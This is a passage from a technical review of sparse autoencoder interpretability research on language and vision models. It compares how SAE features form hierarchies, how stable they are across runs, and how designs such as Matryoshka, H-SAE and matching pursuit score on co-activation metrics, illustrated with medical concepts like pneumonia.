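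Even if the lobes pass a stricter test, they are not evidence of is-a structure. Like a topic in a topic model, a lobe groups features that occur in the same documents, so a medical lobe could mix diseases with their drugs and tests. The phi coefficient can even be higher for a disease and its drug than for a parent concept and its child. Suppose that a feature for disease is active in 20% of blocks, and one for pneumonia in 2%, always together with disease. Their $\phi$ is 0.29. If a feature for amoxicillin is also active in 2% of blocks, and three quarters of those blocks also contain the pneumonia feature, the $\phi$ of amoxicillin and pneumonia is 0.74. The coefficient is also symmetric, so it can't distinguish the parent from the child. The third lobe does add a level by dividing the prose, but the resulting hierarchy classifies documents rather than the things they describe.

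### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured the variance of the cloud of decoder directions along each of its principal components, given by the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. They compared the cloud with a Gaussian one with equal spread in every direction, whose eigenvalues would be nearly equal. The eigenvalues of the decoder directions instead fell roughly as a power of their rank. Over the 100 largest, the exponent was −0.47 at layer 12 but only −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. With these exponents, the hundredth eigenvalue is about 11% of the first at layer 12 and about a third at layer 0. The decay was also steeper for SAE features than for the model's activations. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer components, but they don't test this.

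A taxonomy could contribute to such a spectrum, since Nava and Wyart's trees also produce a few large components for broad divisions and smaller ones for fine divisions. But the eigenvalues only describe how far the cloud extends along each principal axis, so a single Gaussian cloud stretched by the same amounts would have the same spectrum without containing any groups.

Li and colleagues therefore also compared the cloud's entropy with that of such a stretched Gaussian, and concluded that the features are strongly clustered, especially in the middle layers. But the trend across layers is unclear, because the paper describes "clustering entropy" as lower in the middle layers, although by their definition more clustering should make it higher.

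### Maps of chosen concepts

In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) mapped only the features related to concepts they had listed. One list has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as mammals and food, and another has 1,683 academic topics in eight disciplines. For each concept, they searched about 65,000 features at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and retrieved those whose automatically written descriptions were similar to it.

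The feature directions were mapped with both UMAP and Ball Mapper, and the two maps were compared. UMAP projects the directions onto a plane, which can separate directions that are close together in the original space. Ball Mapper treats the directions as points in the original space, covers them with overlapping balls, and links any two balls that share a point.

At layer 0, features for food and for electronic devices were mixed together, while at layer 25 they were mostly separate, as a taxonomy would predict. The academic topics separated less clearly. Some neighbours were related in other ways. One ball contained sugar, honey and bee, the insect that makes honey. At several layers, a search for "fox" retrieved features for Fox News, and their nearest neighbour was wolf, which is related to the animal rather than the broadcaster. Yan and colleagues report no statistics for these patterns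 and no comparison with shuffled categories, so the maps are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

### Days, colours and temperatures

An is-a tree treats the days of the week as equally distant siblings, but language models also represent their order. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a ring of days and smooth shapes for colours, temperatures and ages in the dense activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They call these shapes manifolds. When they gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" vectors to the centre of the "Thursday" vectors, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, which is some evidence that the model uses the shapes.

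An SAE could represent the ring compactly, with a few features that span its plane and are active for every day. It could also tile the ring, with each feature covering a small part, such as one day. If the ring is centred on zero and each of the seven days has its own feature, the decoder cosine is 0.62 for adjacent days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. In the compact version, the features could all be perpendicular. A high decoder cosine would not identify the whole group in either case.

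Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. To see how compactly each SAE represented a shape, they reconstructed the shape from increasing numbers of features. The reconstructions kept improving even when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so the SAEs had spread each shape over many partly redundant features. In artificial data with known shapes, the representation was most compact when the number of active features matched the number of shapes in each input, and allowing more active features made the representation more redundant.

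To represent years, most SAEs had some features for the decade and others for the last digit. A last-digit feature is active for 1987 and 1997 but not for 1988, so it groups years by how they are written rather than by how close they are in time.

To find the features that belong to one shape, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model from physics. It gives a pattern of active and inactive features the probability

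$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 otherwise. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often each feature is active, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct tie between two features after accounting for all the others. Strong negative couplings matter as much as positive ones. Features for Monday and Tuesday may almost never be active on the same token, and this exclusion can itself reveal that they are alternatives.

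Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on three features each for colours, days and temperatures. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature is active given that another is) recovered the three groups most clearly. Decoder cosine and the ordinary correlation of activation strengths did not recover them. The test covers only nine features, and they judged the results by eye from the similarity tables. In a whole SAE, the couplings again identified groups for temperature and colours, as well as one for political bias and a previously unknown one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

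The failure of decoder cosine seems to conflict with the finding that direction predicted co-occurrence in the lobes, but the two studies differ mainly in scale. Li and colleagues sorted thousands of features into a few groups by their activation in blocks of 256 tokens, whereas Bhalla and colleagues had to find small groups by activation on single tokens. Direction may indicate a feature's broad region without identifying the features most closely related to it. Related diagnoses such as bacterial and viral pneumonia are usually alternatives to each other, so couplings might reveal a relationship that decoder cosine and simple co-activation both miss.

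### The effects of removing a feature

Researchers can also compare features by their effects on the model's output. Removing feature $j$ always changes the reconstruction along the same line, by $-z_j d_j$. Later layers combine this change with the rest of the context, so its effect on the output can vary from text to text.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They removed one feature at a time from the reconstruction and recorded the change $\Delta$ in the logits of all tokens, in up to 64 contexts per feature. Their measure of consistency is the average cosine between the changes in different contexts:

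$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

If $C$ is close to 1, the feature has a single effect direction. They tested the other features for weaker patterns, such as effects that vary within only a few dimensions.

The researchers compared two kinds of feature. "Value-like" features carry facts, and the researchers selected them because editing them changes the country that the model assigns to a city. "Pointer-like" features are active on nearly all examples of tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The table gives the results for value-like features with at least eight usable contexts. The Matryoshka SAE is a hierarchical design meant to reduce absorption.

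| SAE type | Value-like features | Effects within a few dimensions | Single effect direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 14.0% | 5 features |
| TopK | 1,167 | 36.3% | 14 features |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 30.3% | 6 features |

Most of the remaining features had diffuse effects or fitted no defined pattern. Pointer-like features were even less regular. Of 239 selections of these features, counted across tasks and SAEs, three had a single effect direction and three had effects within a few dimensions. Even so, removing nine pointer-like features together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average.

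The difference between the two kinds of features may come partly from the experiment. Hoang and colleagues selected them by different methods. Also, the correct output in a copying task changes with the word to be copied, so a feature that helps with copying should affect different tokens in different prompts.

The study leaves largely open whether grouping features by effect gives different groups from grouping them by meaning, because it mainly compares effects of the same feature rather than effects of different features. But the results suggest that groups based on effects would often depend on the context. A feature for France might have effects like those of a feature for Japan when the question is about countries, and like those of a feature for French when it is about languages, even though its decoder direction stays the same. A direct test would remove features with related meanings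 in the same contexts, then compare the distances between their effects with the distances between their decoder directions and with an ontology.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

All these maps depend on the features in a particular dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* argues that no dictionary is uniquely correct. Canonical units would have to be unique, complete and impossible to divide further. The paper tested these properties mainly on GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features.

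To test completeness, the researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some features reduced the smaller SAE's error, so they carried information that it had missed. Others increased the error because they duplicated existing features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". A map of a small dictionary can therefore omit things that the model represents.

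Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes by six perpendicular directions. A small SAE can have one feature for each colour and shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE can have one feature for each of the nine combinations, so that only one is active, which reduces the sparsity penalty. The small SAE's feature directions are all perpendicular, but in the larger SAE, blue square and blue circle have a cosine of 0.5, and blue square minus blue circle equals red square minus red circle. Such sets of four features form exact parallelograms, which exist only because of how the larger SAE divided up the same space.

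The researchers looked for such combinations by training a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of one SAE. It approximated each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic features. The feature for Einstein decomposed into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The feature for rugby decomposed into features for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

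A single decoder direction can combine taxonomic and conceptual relations with features of spelling. In the rugby example, the direction combines rugby's status as a sport (taxonomic), its association with Ireland (conceptual), and the word's first letter, which is unrelated to its meaning. Two features can therefore have a high decoder cosine for any of these reasons, and the cosine alone isn't enough to tell which.

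### Repeated training runs

An SAE's features can change between training runs even if the dictionary size stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical data in identical order and varied only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Two SAEs for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. The percentage shared was lower for larger dictionaries. Some unshared features had good descriptions, so a feature that is easy to interpret may be missing from the next run.

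Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one run, they estimated the probability that another run contains a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The average was about 0.75. This is higher than the shares Paulo and Belrose found, but the criterion ignores the encoder, and the model and the activations also differed. In the next table, a feature is stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of $k$.

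| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK SAEs, but it levelled off at about 8%. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

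The unstable features have some structure. Their decoder directions occupied fewer dimensions than those of the stable features, and the space they spanned was similar from run to run. To show how this can happen, the researchers built an artificial example with 20 of 100 known features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature found in the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. There are many ways to divide a plane into directions, and each run can produce a different one. Bhalla and colleagues similarly explain instability for rings and other shapes, which an SAE can tile in many equally good ways.

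Broad regions of a map may therefore be more stable than the nearest neighbours within them. In medicine, the main concern is the rarer features. In GPT-2, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Most of the unstable features responded to word fragments, punctuation or capitalisation rather than meanings, so features for rare diseases may behave differently. But a specific diagnosis is also rare in most text, so its position on a map from a single run needs checking.

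The published maps have not been checked across random seeds. Paulo and Belrose report, from correspondence with the Google DeepMind team, that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. We therefore can't tell from the lobes of Li and colleagues or the category maps of Yan and colleagues whether a different seed would give the same picture. Bricken and colleagues did see broadly similar neighbourhoods in SAEs of different sizes, but only in two-dimensional projections. A direct test of the lobes would be to retrain the layer 12 SAE from several seeds and repeat the comparison of $\phi$ with decoder cosine on each.

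## Whether specific features activate together with general ones

Unlike decoder cosine and the phi coefficient, conditional activation probabilities can show which of two related features is more general. Suppose a feature for pneumonia is active on 100 notes in a set of clinical notes, a feature for bacterial pneumonia is active on 30, and both are active on 27. The general feature is then active on 90% of the notes that activate the specific one, while the specific feature is active on only 27% of the notes that activate the general one. Researchers can calculate both percentages for every pair of features in an SAE and link the pairs in which one feature nearly always accompanies the other, producing a graph whose links point from general features to specific ones.

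The more frequent feature in each link always becomes the parent, because both percentages have the same numerator. If most notes on pneumonia mention a cough, and coughs are more common than pneumonia, the graph will place pneumonia under cough. This is a relation between a disease and its symptom, but in the graph it looks the same as an is-a link.

### Feature families

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* built hierarchies of this kind in 2024 and called them feature families. The researchers trained the SAEs on embeddings of whole abstracts, about 272,000 from astrophysics and 153,000 from machine learning. They kept only features whose activation a language model could predict well from a short description. For each pair of features, they counted the abstracts on which both were active, divided that count by the frequency of one of the two features, and discarded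 values below 0.1.

They kept a maximum spanning tree of the remaining links, the strongest set of links that connects the features without forming a loop. They pointed each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one. A family is a feature at the top and everything below it. Removing the parents and repeating the procedure revealed smaller, overlapping families.

The median family had five to seven features, depending on the SAE. Between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family that a language model could describe well as a whole. Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) call the pattern of co-activations a sparse block diagonal in *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*, a workshop version of the same work. If we sort the table of co-activations by family, each family forms a block, but the block is mostly empty because children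 are active with their parent and seldom with one another. Parents and children co-occurred about 7 to 12 times as much as siblings did in the astrophysics SAEs, but only 1.2 to 3.5 times as much in the machine learning SAEs.

A taxonomy of alternatives would produce siblings that rarely occur together, but the ratio is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a parent is active on 10% of abstracts and each child on 1%, the ratio will be 10 even if all the features are independent. The machine learning families also look weaker when activation strength is included. In two of the three SAEs, features were about as strongly co-active with features outside their family as with those inside it. The paper suggests that the families could be checked against the Unified Astronomy Thesaurus, but reports no such comparison.

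### Graphs with several parents

*CFM* (2026), which presents a vision model with named concepts, uses a directed graph in which a feature can have several parents. The strength of the link from parent $p$ to child $c$ is a weighted version of the conditional probability:

$$w(p \mid c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\ p \text{ and } c \text{ active}} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\ c \text{ active}} a_c(x)}$$

Here $a_c(x)$ is the child's activation on input $x$, so inputs that activate the child more strongly count more. The graph includes a link if $w$ is above a chosen threshold.

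The published examples of such a graph contain several kinds of relation, and few of them are is-a links. One hierarchy divides a car into its parts, others link objects to their materials, and another connects electricity with solar panels and charging.

### Nested dictionaries

Absorption can stop a general feature from activating on the same inputs as its more specific child features, which removes the co-activation that would have linked them. Several SAEs are designed to prevent this without a predefined hierarchy, unlike TaxoSAE, which follows an existing ontology.

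Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and require the first $m$ of them to reconstruct the input on their own, for several values of $m$. Leaving out an auxiliary term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. The design is named after Russian nesting dolls. In the main experiment, on Gemma-2-2B, the smallest dictionary had 2,048 features and the largest 65,536.

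The two-concept example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent's feature, with direction $p$. If this feature stays active on bacterial pneumonia, which is represented as $p+b$, the small dictionary misses only $b$, and the squared error is 1. If the child has absorbed the parent, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing, and the error is 2. When 5% of inputs are bacterial pneumonia, absorption adds 0.05 to the average squared error, more than eight times the 0.006 it removes from the sparsity penalty.

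Bussmann and colleagues saw the expected difference in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 features, the general feature no longer activated on "Lily", which now had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a specific feature for "Lily" and a general one that also activated on it.

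On the spelling task in Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a batch TopK SAE, both with an average of 40 active features. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per first letter, compared with three for the batch TopK SAE. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

These are large improvements, though only on spelling. The design also orders features without forming a hierarchy, because it doesn't link any specific feature to a particular general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another run.

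### Nested sparsity levels

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, vary the number of active features instead of the size of the dictionary. Their SAE reconstructs each input several times, first from its few strongest features and then from progressively more:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}_{k_i} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{k_i}$ uses the $k_i$ strongest features and $\alpha_i$ is a weight. The features used first can differ from one image to the next, whereas nested dictionaries use the same first group for every input.

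The main result is a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction on CLIP. With more weight on the sparser reconstructions, 83% of activations were zero and the SAE explained more than 99% of the variance. But about 1,050 of the 6,144 features were still active per image, which makes the codes hard to read.

The two-concept example gives little reason to expect the first few features to capture coarse concepts, as Zaigrajew and colleagues do. With only one active feature allowed, a dictionary with absorption reconstructs $p+b$ perfectly, while a dictionary with separate features for $p$ and $b$ can use only one of them and misses half of the squared length. With two allowed, both dictionaries reconstruct it perfectly. If nested sparsity reduces absorption, the most likely reason is that training also includes reconstructions from hundreds or thousands of features, where using one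 fewer makes little difference.

### Matching pursuit

An ordinary SAE calculates the scores of all its features at once. The matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) chooses features one at a time. It selects the feature whose direction has the largest inner product with the input, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the step on the remainder $r$:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_j \cdot r_t)\, d_j$$

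After each selection, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction $d_j$ just chosen. Suppose bacterial pneumonia is at (2, 1, 0) and the dictionary contains a general direction, (1, 0, 0), and a specific one, (0, 1, 0). The SAE first selects the general direction at strength 2, which leaves (0, 1, 0), and then selects the specific direction. The method therefore suits a dictionary made of a general concept and perpendicular differences. Such a dictionary is consistent with Park and colleagues' theorem.

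The paper tests this with 20 artificial concepts: 11 parents, three of which have three children each. An ordinary ReLU SAE and a batch TopK SAE both absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels separate but gave siblings negative cosine similarities, which the true directions did not have. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered the relations both within and between levels, and even it did worse when siblings were very similar.

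The test favours the method somewhat, because the test's artificial concepts at different levels are exactly perpendicular, even in unrelated branches, whereas Park and colleagues' condition concerns only a parent and the difference between the parent and its child. In real image models, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more of the variance than other SAEs at the same sparsity. The features it used together were also closer to perpendicular, although its dictionary as a whole contained more similar directions. The paper presents the design as a tool for studying hierarchical features and does not claim it is better for every purpose.

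### An explicit second level

H-SAE, from Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, builds the parent-child links into the network. A top-level SAE has the general features, and each of these has its own small SAE for specific ones:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Big( z_j d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j x) \Big)$$

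Each parent feature $j$ has its own small SAE, which runs only if the parent is among the $k$ active ones, so a child can never be active without its parent. The matrix $V_j$ projects the input into a low-dimensional space, the small SAE selects one child there, and $U_j$ maps the result back. This design follows Park and colleagues' description of "corgi" as "dog" plus a difference specific to corgis. An extra loss term trains the parents to reconstruct the input without their children.

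Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion residual-stream vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. The H-SAEs reconstructed the vectors better than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level features and showed less absorption on the spelling task. They also used more similar features for a sentence and its translation. The difference between English and French features was 8.4 for the H-SAE and 9.8 for an ordinary SAE, on a scale from 0 to 16 where 0 means that the eight strongest features are identical.

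An H-SAE with 16 children per parent has 17 times as many features as its top level alone, which makes the reconstruction result less surprising. The learned groups make sense, but not all of them are taxonomic. A feature for airports has children for US airports and airport size, and only the first is a kind of airport. A feature for marriage has children for engagement and divorce, and one for the San Francisco Bay Area has a child for Stanford.

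### Requirements for a hierarchy

Each of these designs came with its own tests. Grandien and colleagues compared the designs on the same data by scoring them on seven requirements, and none of the scores needs a labelled hierarchy.

The most basic requirement is that each feature should represent an understandable concept. As a stand-in, they use the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are:

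$$s_m(f) = \frac{\sum_{x,y} \tilde{a}_f(x)\,\tilde{a}_f(y)\,\cos\big(e(x), e(y)\big)}{\sum_{x,y} \tilde{a}_f(x)\,\tilde{a}_f(y)}$$

Here $e(x)$ is the dense embedding of image $x$, and $\tilde{a}_f(x)$ is the feature's activation rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Two requirements concern the arrangement of the graph. A child should be more specific than its parent, and the children of one parent should resemble one another. The abstractness score assumes that a specific concept has more similar images:

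$$s_{ha}(p,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_m(p) < s_m(c) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Sibling similarity, for a parent with $n$ children, is

$$s_{ss}(p) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\bar{e}_i, \bar{e}_j)$$

where $\bar{e}_i$ is the activation-weighted average embedding of the 20 images that activate child $i$ most.

The other four requirements concern activations on individual images. An active child should have an active parent (activation implication), and the parent should usually be at least as strong as the child (activation dominance):

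$$s_{ai}(p,c) = P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$$

$$s_{ad}(p,c) = P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)$$

A general concept usually appears in one of its specific forms, so an active parent should often have an active child (refinement frequency):

$$s_{rf}(p) = P(\text{at least one child active} \mid a_p > 0)$$

Finally, the activations of parents and children should rise together (conditional correlation). This score is the Spearman correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child, over all images with at least one active child:

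$$s_{cc}(p) = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\Big(a_p,\ \max_{c} a_c \,\Big|\, \text{at least one child active}\Big)$$

Grandien and colleagues do not expect every image to satisfy these requirements. A model's confidence that an image shows an egg can reasonably be higher than its confidence that the egg came from a chicken.

### A worked example

The following activations are made up. They show a parent feature for pneumonia and two children on eight chest X-rays.

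| X-ray | Pneumonia | Bacterial pneumonia | Viral pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The bacterial feature is active on X-rays 1 to 4, and its parent is also active on three of them, so activation implication is 0.75. The parent is at least as strong as the bacterial feature on two of those three, so dominance is 0.67. The parent is active on seven X-rays in total, and at least one of its children is also active on five of them, so refinement frequency is 0.71. The conditional correlation, calculated over X-rays 1 to 6, is −0.90.

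Suppose the monosemanticity score is 0.6 for the pneumonia feature and 0.7 for the bacterial one. The pair then scores 1 for abstractness, because the child's images are more alike than the parent's. If the average embeddings of the two children have a cosine of 0.8, their sibling similarity is 0.8.

X-ray 4 shows ordinary, or hard, absorption. It contributes to the negative correlation, which would still be −0.82 without it. On the other X-rays, the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption.

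Their study would exclude the bacterial pair before scoring. Its graph includes a link only if the weighted share $w(p \mid c)$ is at least 0.9, and this pair's share is (2 + 3 + 4)/15 = 0.60. The viral pair has a share of 1, so it would stay. With only that link left, average implication would improve from 0.88 to 1 and refinement frequency would worsen from 0.71 to 0.29, even though the activations would be the same.

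### The graphs that SAEs produce

Grandien and colleagues trained SAEs on three models' encodings of captioned web images. CLIP and DINOv2 each produced one embedding per image. Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images, produced residual-stream vectors for 280 patches of each image. The SAEs had about 6,144 features, and each input activated 64 of them.

For CLIP and DINOv2, the researchers built the graph from 500,000 images and calculated the scores on another 500,000. They removed rarely active features, very small groups, and parents whose children made up more than 5% of the dictionary from the graph. They also removed any link that a longer path already implied. For H-SAE, they kept the built-in hierarchy instead.

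The table gives averages over three training runs. The last three columns show the percentage of features in the graph that are at least two steps below the top (grandchildren or deeper). EWG-SAE assigns different sparsity weights to separate groups of features.

| SAE type | Features in CLIP graph | Parents in CLIP graph | Deep features, CLIP | Deep features, DINOv2 | Deep features, Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
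| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 4% | 12% | 3% |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | <1% | 0% | 2% |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 34% | 16% | 20% |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0% |

An ordinary TopK SAE already contains many sensible groups of features. About a third of its features appeared in the CLIP graph, and the groups scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity. But parent features were often active without any of their children, and parent and child activation strengths were inconsistent.

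Only the nested-sparsity SAE produced a clearly deeper hierarchy, though its lead over TopK was small on DINOv2. In one of its groups, a feature for birds has a child for chickens, which has children for roosters, hens and eggs. The same group includes angels, probably because of their wings. A group for "pool" contains both swimming pools and billiards, which look nothing alike but share a word in CLIP's training captions.

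Much of the extra depth may come from near-duplicates. About 1,700 features in the nested-sparsity SAE on CLIP had a sibling with a Jaccard similarity above 0.5, meaning that the two were active together on more than half of the images that activated either. The average similarity to the closest sibling rose from 0.07 at the top level to 0.49 just below it. Abstractness differed clearly between those two levels but changed little further down. The lower levels therefore contain features that often activate together, but the evidence doesn't show that these features represent increasingly specific concepts.

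The nested-dictionary SAE did better than TopK on the co-activation scores overall, but its abstractness was close to chance. Its smallest dictionary had only 96 features, compared with 2,048 in the work of Bussmann and colleagues. Such a small dictionary is prone to feature hedging, which could explain the result, but Grandien and colleagues did not test this.

The matching-pursuit SAE yielded no graph on CLIP embeddings, although it reconstructed them best, missing 6% of the variance compared with 11% for TopK. Subtracting each selected feature probably makes similar features less likely to be active together, so few pairs exceed the threshold. With another similarity measure, the researchers obtained a graph of 504 features. However, the parent was active on only 12% of the inputs that activated the child, and the child was more specific than the parent in just 3% of links. The method's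 success with artificial trees therefore did not extend to these embeddings.

The threshold of 0.9 affects all the graphs except H-SAE's. It guarantees high activation implication and excludes the pairs with the most hard absorption before scoring begins. Using separate images to build and score the graphs prevents some overfitting but does not remove this selection. Changing the threshold or the similarity measure left the ranking of the designs mostly unchanged, so the ranking is more reliable than the absolute scores. The graph sizes also varied little between training runs (2,120 ± 42 features for TopK), but graphs of the same size can contain different features and links.

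### Stronger children and weaker parents

Soft absorption follows from the same geometry as hard absorption. Suppose that an input is $p + sb$, where $s$ is the strength of the part specific to bacterial pneumonia, and that the child's decoder direction points along $\delta p + b$. The input has the exact decomposition

$$p + sb = (1 - \delta s)\,p + s(\delta p + b)$$

so the parent's activation must be $1 - \delta s$. If $\delta$ is 0.3, the parent's activation is 0.7 when $s = 1$ and 0.4 when $s = 2$. Above $s = 3.3$ it would have to be negative, so the parent switches off and the absorption becomes hard.

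Grandien and colleagues found the negative correlation that this model predicts in a substantial number of groups for every type of SAE they scored. The average correlation was positive for every type, however, so parent features do not generally activate less strongly when their children activate more strongly. Nested training reduced hard absorption but left many cases of soft absorption. In H-SAE, parent and child features reliably activated together, but the strengths of their activations were poorly correlated.

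A low score can occur without absorption. If $\delta$ is zero, the parent stays at 1 whatever the child's activation, so the features are correct but have no positive correlation. The child also becomes stronger than the parent when $s$ exceeds 1, which lowers the dominance score. Positive correlation requires the evidence for both concepts to vary together, as it might when an object fills more of the image. Clearly negative correlations are therefore better evidence of soft absorption than weak positive ones or low dominance.

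Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with a consistent hierarchy might be more useful than a sparser one without one. The nested-sparsity SAE's better co-activation fits this suggestion, but its design differs from TopK in other ways.

### Why H-SAE scored near zero on abstractness

Random pairs would score 0.5 on abstractness, so a score near zero means that the images activating an H-SAE child were almost always less similar to one another than those activating its parent. For example, one parent represents living rooms and kitchens, but its children have no clear connection to either, and the images that most strongly activate one child have no visible theme. H-SAE's built-in links ensured that parents and children were active together, but did not make the children meaningful.

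The score cannot distinguish a broad concept from an incoherent one, because both have dissimilar images. H-SAE's children therefore count as "abstract" even though many of them are just noisy, and a noisy parent could wrongly get a good score. Grandien and colleagues tested the measure on ImageNet, an image collection whose classes have a known hierarchy, and found that the child was more specific in 94% of links. But they used the true class labels as activations, so the test did not include noisy features.

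H-SAE may also have been at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had only 361 parents. With 32 active on each image, the average parent was active on about 9% of images. The average was about 0.2% of inputs in Muchane and colleagues' largest H-SAE, which had about 16,000 parents, also with 32 active. A parent active on 9% of images has to be very broad, and 16 children are unlikely to divide it into recognisable concepts. The negative result is convincing for this small H-SAE on images, but it is weak evidence about larger ones trained on language models.

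### From images to medical text

All the scores in this comparison come from images, where the objects in a scene appear together, so "tennis" easily becomes a parent of "tennis racket". With embeddings of whole clinical notes, amoxicillin would probably become a child of an infection that nearly always appears in the same notes.

SAEs trained on separate tokens should have fewer such links. Gemma-4's image patches are closer to separate tokens than whole images are, and the designs ranked much the same on both. But neighbouring patches of a photograph have more in common than a drug and a disease mentioned in different sentences do.

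With medical text, researchers could take parent-child pairs from SNOMED CT instead of selecting them by co-activation. They could match features to the ontology's concepts and calculate the four co-activation scores for every pair, including those with hard absorption. Comparing these scores with those of disease-drug pairs that have similar frequencies and rates of co-occurrence would show whether high scores are specific to parent-child pairs.

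## Probes and interventions that compare sparse features with dense activations

A co-activation graph can place pneumonia under cough because its links carry no labels. A probe avoids this problem by learning from examples labelled by people. Researchers can use the same labels to train one probe on the dense activations and another on the SAE's features, then compare their accuracy. They can also change the features and see whether the model's output changes.

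### What each test can establish

A linear probe on dense activations $x$ gives each input a score, $w \cdot x + c$, with weights $w$ learned from labelled examples. If the probe does well on new examples, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to detect the property. The model may still make little use of it, as the editing experiments of Sakata and colleagues suggest.

A probe on a sparse code usually has access to only a few features, a set $S$ of size $k$:

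$$s = \sum_{j \in S} v_j z_j + c$$

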